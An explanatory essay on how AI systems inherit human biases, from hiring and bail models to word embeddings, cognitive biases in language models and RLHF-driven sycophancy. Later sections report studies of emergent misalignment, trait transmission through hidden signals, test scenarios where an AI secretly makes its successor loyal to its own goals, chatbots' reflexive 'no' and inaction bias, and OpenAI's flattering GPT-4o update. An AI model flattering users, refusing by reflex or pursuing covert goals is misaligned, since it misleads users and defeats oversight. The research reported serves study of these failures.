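A stand-in like cost is called a proxy outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists others, including re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending and a supervisor's review for job performance. The paper also points out that a decision can change the outcome being predicted. Enrolling someone in a treatment programme may improve their health while raising their costs, so a model trained on costs could mistake successful treatment for greater need. At the bank, a high interest rate might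 push a borrower into default and make the officer's original doubts look justified.

Because these problems can occur together, an engineer can't assume that training a model on outcomes instead of past decisions will remove a prejudice. A bank that predicts repayment still needs to check whose repayments it observed and whether its staff recorded them the same way for everyone.

### How inconsistent recruiters can train a better model

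Businesses often train hiring software on past decisions anyway. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a company whose software predicted which applicants would receive a job offer. The training data counted people whom recruiters had never interviewed as failures. The software was the third kind of model in the table above, which becomes harsher towards a group as past prejudice against it grows, yet it outperformed the recruiters.

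These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Rambachan and Roth compare a model trained on a more prejudiced person's decisions with one trained on a less prejudiced person's decisions. Cowgill compares a model with the person it replaces. A model can inherit some of a recruiter's prejudice and still choose better than the recruiter does.

Cowgill's explanation is that recruiters are inconsistent. The earlier argument for copying human judgement was that a model averages out inconsistency. In hiring, inconsistency can also provide information, because when a prejudiced recruiter sometimes selects applicants they would usually reject, the results show how others like them would have done.

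A hypothetical recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two people to interview. One is from a group he favours and has a 20% chance of passing, while the other is from a group he disfavours and has a 60% chance. He usually picks the first, but his mood varies, and he picks the second 30 times out of 100. The records then show 18 successes from the disfavoured group and 14 from the favoured one. A model that predicts recorded successes will always choose the disfavoured candidate, producing 60 successes in 100 interviews, compared with the recruiter's 32.

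If his mood makes him choose the better candidate only 20 times in 100, the records show 12 successes from the disfavoured group and 16 from the favoured one. The model then always chooses the weaker candidate and gets 20 successes, compared with the recruiter's 28, because it never lapses from his prejudice as he did. With these success rates, the model switches to the better candidate only if the recruiter chose that candidate more than 25 times in 100. The larger the difference between the candidates, the fewer lapses are needed for the model to switch.

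Even on the right side of that line, the model keeps some of the prejudice. With 30 choices in 100, the better candidates look about 1.3 times as promising as the others, when they are really three times as promising. In Cowgill's theory, the records show the true ratio only if recruiters choose at random. If interviewers then mark down the disfavoured group severely enough, no amount of inconsistency in choosing candidates helps.

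A high accuracy score can therefore mislead engineers who are deciding whether to use a model. A model can predict a consistent recruiter's decisions very accurately, but it can learn least about a recruiter's mistakes from such consistent records. The records of a prejudiced but erratic recruiter are harder to predict and may produce a more useful model.

### The résumé-screening experiment

Cowgill's field experiment covered about 40,000 applications for software engineering jobs at one location of a large company. The company had trained its software on several hundred thousand earlier applications. The software estimated that about 800 of the new applicants had at least a 10% chance of an offer, and a random draw guaranteed half of them an interview. Human screeners decided whom to interview from the other half, as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

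Screeners would have interviewed about half of the software's choices anyway. The guarantee added interviews for another 30%, whom the screeners would have rejected. If 400 of the software's choices had the guarantee and 400 did not, that means roughly 120 additional interviews. Dividing the additional job offers by the additional interviews gives the success rate of candidates whom only the software selected.

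About 37% of those candidates passed. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the software and the screeners approved, and once hired they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The software also selected more people without referrals, experience or degrees from elite colleges, and more women and members of racial minorities.

The experiment measured productivity crudely, by lines of code added and deleted. The draft of March 2020 states that the gains came from candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently, but its results section on noise is empty. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that a model trained on biased decisions can beat the people who made them, but less reason to think that their inconsistency explains why.

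It also suggests caution about judging software by its weights. A model may deduct points for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants, if recruiters had been penalising them more. An auditor who reads only the weights would see the penalty and miss the improvement. To find out whom the software helps, the auditor has to compare its choices with those recruiters would have made.

### People whose outcomes nobody sees

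At bail hearings, judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, partly by predicting what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model to make that prediction. The selective labels problem affected both the training and the testing of the model, because they knew what happened only to defendants who were released.

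They used the fact that courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 and a strict one releases 80. The model can pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail hypothetically. The outcomes for the remaining 80 are known because the lenient judge released them. If they committed fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the model chose better than the strict judge.

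In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They found that the model could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities. No court had tested these estimates by following the model.

The main objection is that judges may know things that aren't in the file. Suppose two defendants have identical files, but one has a family in court who promise to bring him back for trial. The judge releases him and jails the other. The released man behaves well, so the model predicts that people with this file are safe to release, including the one in jail. The same private information produces bias reversal. It may also make a model look better than the judge, because no outcomes are recorded for the defendants the judge was right to jail. Comparing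 strict and lenient judges reduces the problem, but it provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would jail. Judges may also have aims that a single prediction leaves out, such as preventing violent crime.

The missing outcomes affect people as well as models. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides? How algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* (2025) points out that no one can observe mistakes after a "harsh" choice such as jail or a refused loan. This may lead the bank officer to refuse more people, and a model trained on her approvals then learns the same caution.

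One way to fill the gap is to follow people after a rejection. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), a field experiment on AI assessments of job applicants, tracked how applicants later fared in the labour market. The AI's assessments predicted their later employment success substantially better than human recruiters' did. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on one employer's choice of whom to hire. But success in the labour market is itself a proxy for ability. If other employers share the recruiters' prejudices, a capable applicant may do badly everywhere, and a tool that predicts this correctly will seem to confirm that rejecting them was right.

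The bank could also create the missing outcomes deliberately, by approving a small random sample of the self-employed applicants its officer would refuse and seeing how many repay. Cowgill notes that planned experiments produce information far more efficiently than the accidental ones caused by people's moods, though some people consider them unethical. The bank would lose money on some of the loans. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing a random sample of the defendants its judges think dangerous, so bail models will probably keep learning from judges' choices.

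## Which biases and bad habits language models take from human writing

The writing used to train the hypothetical bank's language model can affect how the model's summaries describe self-employed people, even though few of the writers ever approved a loan. To predict text well, a model has to learn which words people tend to put together.

Suppose writers put "late with payments" near "self-employed" twice as often as near "salaried". Training then pushes the model to make the phrase more likely after "self-employed", even if nobody wrote that self-employed people are unreliable. This happens whether the pattern comes from repayment records, prejudice or a newspaper habit of reporting on failed businesses. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the same point about gender in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. If male names appear near the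 word "philosopher" more often than female names do, a model asked to describe a philosopher will probably describe a man.

A language model that always picks the most likely continuation leaves out people's scattered mistakes, but its output can also be more lopsided than the text it learned from. If 80% of the philosophers in that text are men, all the philosophers the model describes will be men. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites a case from image labelling where models showed more gender bias than their training data.

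### Stereotypes in word statistics

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) provided the early demonstration for text in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They started from the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys and usually respond faster when two things they associate share a key. For example, most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do.

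A program has no comparable reaction time, so Caliskan and colleagues measured distances between words. They used GloVe, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers based on which other words appear near it. Words that keep similar company get similar lists. For each flower or insect, they calculated:

association = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

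They then compared the two groups:

effect size = (average for flowers − average for insects) ÷ standard deviation across all the flower and insect words

Caliskan and colleagues used text from the web to reproduce a range of biases known from tests on people. Some were harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects, while others concerned race and gender. A third group reflected facts, such as how many men and women work in each occupation. Even an accurate association can do harm. If a hospital used a model to score nursing applicants by how typical they seem, it would mark men down because most nurses are women.

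GloVe's word associations are unusually clean evidence that AI systems inherit human biases. Nobody rated its answers or trained it to be polite, so the associations had to come from the text. But an association between words isn't a decision about a person, and the chatbots people now consult go through several more stages of training.

### Separating the stages of training

Dentella and colleagues argue that text also carries cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from sound reasoning. In the framing effect, for example, most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates mean the same thing. If people also write more approvingly about treatments described by their survival rates, a model can learn the preference without having a human fear of death.

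*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separates three possible sources of such biases. One is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Another is the data used for fine-tuning, a later stage that in this study trained models on examples of good answers. The third is chance, since a random seed sets details such as the order in which a model sees its examples.

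Itzhak and colleagues drew a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, that links these sources to two kinds of bias. Latent bias is a tendency inside the model that can't be seen directly, and observed bias is what appears in its answers. They assumed that pretraining mainly shapes the latent bias and that chance affects only the observed bias. The open question was how much the fine-tuning data contributed.

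Itzhak and colleagues took two models whose developers had published their training data. OLMo-7B had been fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5-11B on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 kinds of language task. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on each collection, using three random seeds each time, which produced 12 models. The models trained on Tulu-2 should show similar biases if the biases came from the fine-tuning data, while the versions of OLMo should show similar biases if they came from pretraining.

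They tested for 32 biases. The tests for 30 of these came from a set of 30,000 that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues presented in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). Each test has two versions. In one test, a manager must choose what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure, and the second version first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. A model that chooses a higher share after seeing the 74% shows anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model showed the bias in the same direction as people typically do.

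The measured biases varied partly by chance. Three copies of OLMo fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on preference for the status quo. Averaging over seeds made the patterns steadier, and the averages correlated with the scores of the developers' own versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

Itzhak and colleagues then measured how well the models fell into groups, using a score that is 0 when a model is no closer to its own group than to the other and 1 when the groups are perfectly separate. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Grouping by pretraining also scored higher than grouping by fine-tuning data among versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, that had been fine-tuned by other researchers.

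These scores don't divide the biases into shares, so they can't show that pretraining explains some percentage of them. They also describe a modest effect. Models with different pretraining were on average about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, and for fine-tuning data the difference was about 4%. The averages for single biases are more revealing:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
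|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Hindsight (past events seem predictable) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Belief bias on valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion (losses outweigh equal gains) | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Endowment effect (overvaluing what one owns) | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Optimism | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
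| Stereotyping | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The framing effect, hindsight bias and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) depend on the pretrained model. Loss aversion instead depends on the fine-tuning data, appearing after fine-tuning on Tulu-2 but not on Flan, whichever pretrained model is used.

The models do not show every human bias. Their scores for optimism and stereotyping are close to zero throughout the table, and the endowment effect is reversed on average in all four columns. That reversal may not be robust, since the developers' own version of OLMo scored −0.01. Itzhak and colleagues tested only models, so the table shows the direction of a model's bias but not whether it is weaker than a person's.

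"Pretraining" also covers more than human writing here. OLMo and T5 differ in size and internal design as well as in training text, and any of these could produce the different patterns. Both models also learned from text that people wrote, and the grouping scores would not detect a bias that both acquired equally from it, because that bias would not help tell them apart.

### Moral advice and chatbot training

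In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) attribute these biases to a later stage of training. They gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four chatbots, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. When self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, the chatbots chose more altruistically than the people did. In the other dilemmas, which set costs and benefits against moral rules, the chatbots showed a stronger bias than the people towards doing nothing (omission bias).

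A second study, with 474 people, found another bias in most of the models, which leaned towards answering "no" whichever way a dilemma was worded, so their advice could change with the wording. The people did not share this bias. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether to leave the call and help, and the other asks whether to stay on the call rather than help. Someone who prefers inaction would answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, whereas most of the models leaned towards "no" on both. A third study, using everyday dilemmas from Reddit, found both biases again.

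Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chatbot version showed both biases strongly, but the pretrained version did not. Neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. So whether fine-tuning produces these biases depends partly on its content.

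This conflicts less with Itzhak's results than it seems to, because Itzhak's pretrained models also showed little bias before fine-tuning on the three measures reported for them. On belief bias for valid arguments, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original fine-tuning, and OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Fine-tuning made the bias visible in both models, but something in the pretrained models apparently determined its direction.

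Later training is the more likely source of the "no" bias, since both the human participants and the pretrained model lacked it. The source of omission bias is less clear. Chatbot training may have strengthened a habit learned from human text, or it may have rewarded caution and produced behavior that only resembles the human habit. A pretrained model may also answer less consistently, which would hide a tendency it already had. One family of models isn't enough to settle this, but applying Itzhak's swap to Cheung's dilemmas would help.

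Other studies also give mixed answers about which training stage is responsible. Research described in The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* found that Centaur matched human behaviour better than ordinary chatbots did, even on new tasks. The researchers recommend pretrained models for simulating people. But *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports preliminary evidence of a bias without any chatbot training. Models tended to choose options that had done well relative to their alternatives, sometimes over options that paid more.

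### Flaws with no human original

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found another flaw that people don't seem to share. They had GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek play a 100-round game. In every round, the models chose between two planets, each of which held gold 25% of the time. People in an earlier experiment had divided their choices almost evenly.

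At the least random setting, each model chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% or more of its games. The models nearly always started with planet X and rarely switched after a loss. In some settings, DeepSeek chose each planet half the time on average across games, as people do, but only because it stuck with X in some games and Y in others.

The rigidity did not reduce the models' rewards here, because the planets were equally good. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models mostly found the better one and earned close to the maximum. The rigidity would do more harm if the better planet changed partway through, which the game did not test.

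A model that sticks with early successes could develop a prejudice in hiring without a prejudiced person to start it. Suppose its first hire happens to come from one town and does well. If the model keeps hiring from that town, it gets no evidence about candidates from elsewhere, and its records seem to support the choice. This is an example of the selective labels problem. In an experiment by Addison Wu and colleagues, models developed biases towards invented social groups, although the experimenters had controlled the candidates' actual quality.

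The 2026 studies discussed here mostly used models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are better evidence about how such biases arise than about how biased the newest models are.

### Whether a model only repeats textbook examples

Psychology books and websites often describe the famous bias experiments, so a model that prefers the treatment with the 90% survival rate may be completing a familiar passage, and might show no framing effect in a real decision. Familiarity can also hide a bias. A model that has learned to answer "they are equal" to the famous question may still respond to framing in a case that no book discusses.

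Malberg's tests partly answer the objection that models are reciting textbook experiments, because they use 200 business scenarios from 25 industries, with varying details. A textbook is unlikely to pair a manager's decision about testing equipment with the number 74%. A model could still recognise an anchoring experiment despite the new details, but recitation would tend to produce the textbook result. Recitation therefore doesn't easily explain OLMo's reversed belief bias, or the "no" bias, which isn't a standard human bias that textbooks would describe.

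A test's results may still depend on its wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views did not hold up. In earlier work on relative value, telling models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing nearly removed the bias. A high score on one version of a test is therefore weak evidence of a general habit. The evidence is much stronger if the bias survives new scenarios, new labels and a reversed question, but few studies check all three.

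Dentella and colleagues also question whether removing these biases would improve decisions. A doctor who describes a treatment by its survival rate may be conveying something about the alternatives, and it isn't foolish for a patient to respond to that. They add that choosing how to correct a bias is a value judgement. This is a fair objection to removing every human-like bias on principle, but it doesn't justify a model giving opposite advice about the same phone call.

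### Covert prejudice and proposed remedies

Stereotyping scored near zero in Itzhak's tests, but those tests openly mention the group a person belongs to. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that models pass such tests while acting on prejudices that the tests miss. Their essay comments on existing research and includes no new experiment.

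The most troubling example Marin-Llobet and colleagues give is Valentin Hofmann and colleagues' work on dialect. When researchers asked about African Americans directly, the models described them positively. But when given the same content in African American English and in Standard American English, several models were more likely to assign the African American English speaker a lower-status job, convict them and sentence them to death. Marin-Llobet and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences teaches a model to give unbiased answers without removing the association that drives its decisions. A bank that only asked its model about self-employed people would therefore learn very little about bias in the model's summaries.

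Lehr and Banaji also reject the idea that models just mirror their training data. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, written with Yash Lothe, found that GPT-4o's judgements of competence from faces were more biased than human ones. The difference remained when the model rated faces on a nine-point scale instead of choosing between two. But the instructions told the model to rely on its instincts when unsure, and the researchers call for tests without that instruction.

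Some claims in the commentary go further than the research supports. It says that text reproduced "each and every one" of the human implicit associations, but Caliskan and colleagues claimed only a range of them. It also says that most biases have persisted or worsened in newer models. That may be true of several social biases, but Dentella and colleagues cite work finding fewer cognitive biases in more recent models, so it is probably a mistake to look for a single trend across all biases.

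Marin-Llobet and colleagues don't expect anyone to remove bias completely, so their remedies concentrate on measuring it and giving companies reasons to reduce it:

- A public registry would publish independent tests of each model, covering hidden biases as well as stated ones.
- Minimum standards would tighten gradually, as they do for refrigerators, so that new models could not be more biased than the standard allows.
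- Regulators could keep highly biased models out of high-stakes work, as they restrict medicines with side effects.
- Developers would pay a tax that rises with a model's bias and its sales or use.
- Developers would share legal liability with the organisations that use their models, and would carry more of it if they had failed to disclose a bias.
- Researchers would get access to copies of a model from successive stages of training, to older models and to information about data sources.

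All but the last two depend heavily on a reliable score. If changing "Case 1" to "(A)" can change the result, a company could dispute its tax bill or adjust its model to fit the published wording. The proposed registry would use successive versions of a shared set of tests, which helps only if each version contains something developers haven't trained for. Companies may also have no reliable way to comply. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users* tested 18 methods of reducing bias and related faults, and none worked in every case.

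The most useful proposal for the dispute over where models' biases come from seems to be giving outside researchers copies of a model from each stage of training. Itzhak and colleagues had to work with small models whose training data was public. With copies of a commercial chatbot, researchers could run the same tests before and after its training on human ratings and see when a bias appeared.

### How one bad habit spreads

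Models can pick up vices as well as biases. There is now good evidence that training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct can affect its conduct in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developers and users.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security weakness and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of similar requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming, including saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same training, the rate of misaligned answers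 was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal.

A hypothetical example shows why that could follow from learning to predict text. Suppose 99% of the assistants in the training text are honest and 1% are saboteurs. Honest assistants supply insecure code without a warning 1% of the time, and saboteurs do so 90% of the time. After one such answer, the chance that the assistant is a saboteur is 48%, and after two it is 99%. A good predictor will then assign a higher probability to everything else that saboteurs write, on any subject. If the user had asked for insecure code,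 both types would have supplied it, so the chance that the assistant was a saboteur would have stayed at 1%.

On this account, the model learned from human writing that one vice tends to go with others. The results of actual training don't fit this account neatly. GPT-4o still answered most questions normally, and misaligned answers became more common when a question asked for a reply in a code-like format. If a single new character had taken over the whole model, formatting should matter less.

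*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Betley and colleagues found the same spread of misalignment in a pretrained model without such training, which suggests that erosion isn't the whole explanation. They warn against relying on the exact rates, though, because the pretrained model answered everything in code, and some answers could count as both insecure code and misaligned.

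It's less clear that ordinary human failings would have this effect, because most of the experiments used material that other models had generated. In one study, training on incorrect answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, but the model gave incoherent answers too, so the misalignment may partly reflect a general loss of coherence. If the bank fine-tuned its software on the officer's files, including the incomes she rounds up before a deadline, the software might become less honest elsewhere. But a few inflated figures among thousands of honest ones are a much weaker signal than 6,000 pieces of sabotaged code.

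Checking training data for visible misconduct may not be enough to keep a model from picking up bad traits. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned.

### What models learn from stories about AI

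Fiction and safety research contain many accounts of machines that deceive their makers. A model trained on these accounts and then told that it is an AI assistant may predict that it should behave like those machines. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only what the text contained about AI.

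One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text with most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human characters filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's added documents and well in the other's.

Each model then answered 4,174 questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model was designing its successor and had to choose whether to secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions, and the rest tested whether the effect carried over to other situations.

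| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The result for good examples is strong, and it carried over to questions without matching documents, which answers the textbook objection fairly well. The result for bad examples is weak because a model that picked options at random would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time, so 51% could reflect confusion as easily as malice. There was also no increase on the other questions. The filtered model is better evidence that people's writing about AI does harm, because it chose the misaligned option less often on both sets of questions.

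The difference persisted after further training. Once all four models had learned to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, Tice and colleagues told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained with good examples still chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained with bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary one. It may be easier to train a model out of conduct that it has learned to represent clearly.

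Adding good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, but average scores on general ability tests dropped by 2 to 4 percentage points.

A language model can pick up bad conduct from writers who only describe it, such as a safety researcher who warns that an AI might lie or a novelist who invents a murderous computer. This differs from inheriting a prejudice, because the writers need not have the flaw themselves. Making the writers more moral would therefore not remove the behavior, but improving the examples the model learns from might.

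It is unclear how far these results apply to commercial chatbots. The models were small, each version had only one full training run, and the models only had to choose between two options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Tice and colleagues also left out several kinds of later training that leading companies use, including training on automatically checked tasks.

They also found that good examples in pretraining did not protect a model against emergent misalignment. A bank that buys a well-behaved model and fine-tunes it on its own files should therefore retest the model's behavior with questions unrelated to loans.

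## Why training on human approval teaches a rater's mistakes as well as values

When staff at the invented bank compare two summaries of a loan application, the supplier records which one they prefer, but not whether they chose it because it was accurate or because it confirmed what they already thought.

### How choices become a score

The model that engineers fit to raters' choices is a reward model. It gives every answer a number, the reward, written r(A) for answer A. Engineers commonly link rewards to choices with a logistic function, in a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

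probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The constant e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the two rewards affects the probability. If the rewards are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of picking A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. An algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If they picked A in 55 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in A's favor is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2.

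Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare an answer that agrees with it and one that corrects it. The raters value accuracy, but they often can't tell which answer is accurate, so accuracy adds only 0.2 to the reward, while agreement adds 0.4. The agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher, and raters prefer it in 55% of the comparisons.

When the user's belief is true, the accurate answer also agrees with the user. It scores 0.6 higher than the alternative, and raters prefer it 65% of the time. If most users are right about most things, raters will usually prefer accurate answers, and a supplier who checks the raters' work may find nothing wrong.

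### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers adjust the language model towards high rewards. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how RLHF affects a preference like this one. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and they study the case where the model endorses a user's false belief.

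Engineers usually penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal solution to that problem, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes. A lead of 0.2 for agreeing answers multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β). If the model originally agreed with 30% of false beliefs, the result is:

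| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

The raters preferred agreement only 55% of the time, but the most heavily trained model agrees 96% of the time. Training amplifies the raters' preference even though the reward model predicts their choices exactly.

Optimisation amplifies whichever preference is present. If answers that corrected a false belief had scored 0.2 higher than answers that agreed with it, a β of 20 would have reduced agreement from 30% to under 1%. The result also depends on the starting point. A model that originally agreed with 1% of false beliefs would reach only 2.7% at a β of 5, so firm knowledge gives a model some protection.

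Average rewards can also mislead an engineer. Suppose every correcting answer gets a reward of 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers get −0.5 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, gets 2. Agreeing answers then have a lower average reward, and very light training (a β of 0.1) makes them slightly less common. With stronger training (a β of 3), agreeing answers make up 95% of the output, and nearly all of them are the charming kind.

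Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

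They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment supports the second half of the explanation, which links rewards to behaviour. It provides less evidence for the first half, because it measured reward models and not the people whose choices shaped them.

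The main evidence about raters comes from an older paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues, who cite this result, suggest that raters may find agreement kinder or more supportive, or may share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct.

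If the second reason is important, sycophancy should be worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it. If they are right, the bank's arrangement would be bad, because the officer rates summaries of cases she has already formed a view on.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also collect ratings from the person who asked. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained using these ratings as an additional reward signal. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

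OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings probably added to the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers.

A modest change of weights could reverse the direction of training. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal favours correction by 0.3 and user ratings favour agreement by 0.5. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, correction leads by 0.14. If the weights are 60% and 40%, agreement leads by 0.02. Although that lead is small, every further round of optimisation now pushes the model towards agreement.

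OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations required before launch measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was a poor check on a model that had learned to please users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, a decision it later called wrong.

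OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. It also changed its training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy across 106 language models, notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a reward signal meant to reduce sycophancy.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and the account reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The account is good evidence that a company can make a model more sycophantic without intending to, and that users may like the result at first. It doesn't establish how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the ratings.

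### Deference that comes before the ratings

Training on human approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Some earlier studies found that pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions before anyone had rated their answers, though others found almost no agreement until later training.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers have been measuring two different habits, and that counting changed answers also mixes up how much a hint influences a model with how confident the model was beforehand. Suppose one model gives the right answer 20 times the probability of a wrong one, and a user's hint cuts that ratio by a factor of 10. The right answer is still twice as likely, so the model's answer doesn't change. A second model starts with a ratio of only 3 to 1, and a hint that cuts it by a factor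 of 5 is enough to change its answer. A count of changed answers would rate the second model as more easily influenced, although the hint moved it less.

Yao and colleagues measured the two separately in 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and varied who made the claim and how reliable that person was. In a separate test, they let the model answer first and then objected.

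Every pretrained model's answers already shifted toward claims made in the question, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. The sources had the same order of influence in the later versions. This deference is only partly a flaw, because a professor's opinion is evidence that deserves some weight.

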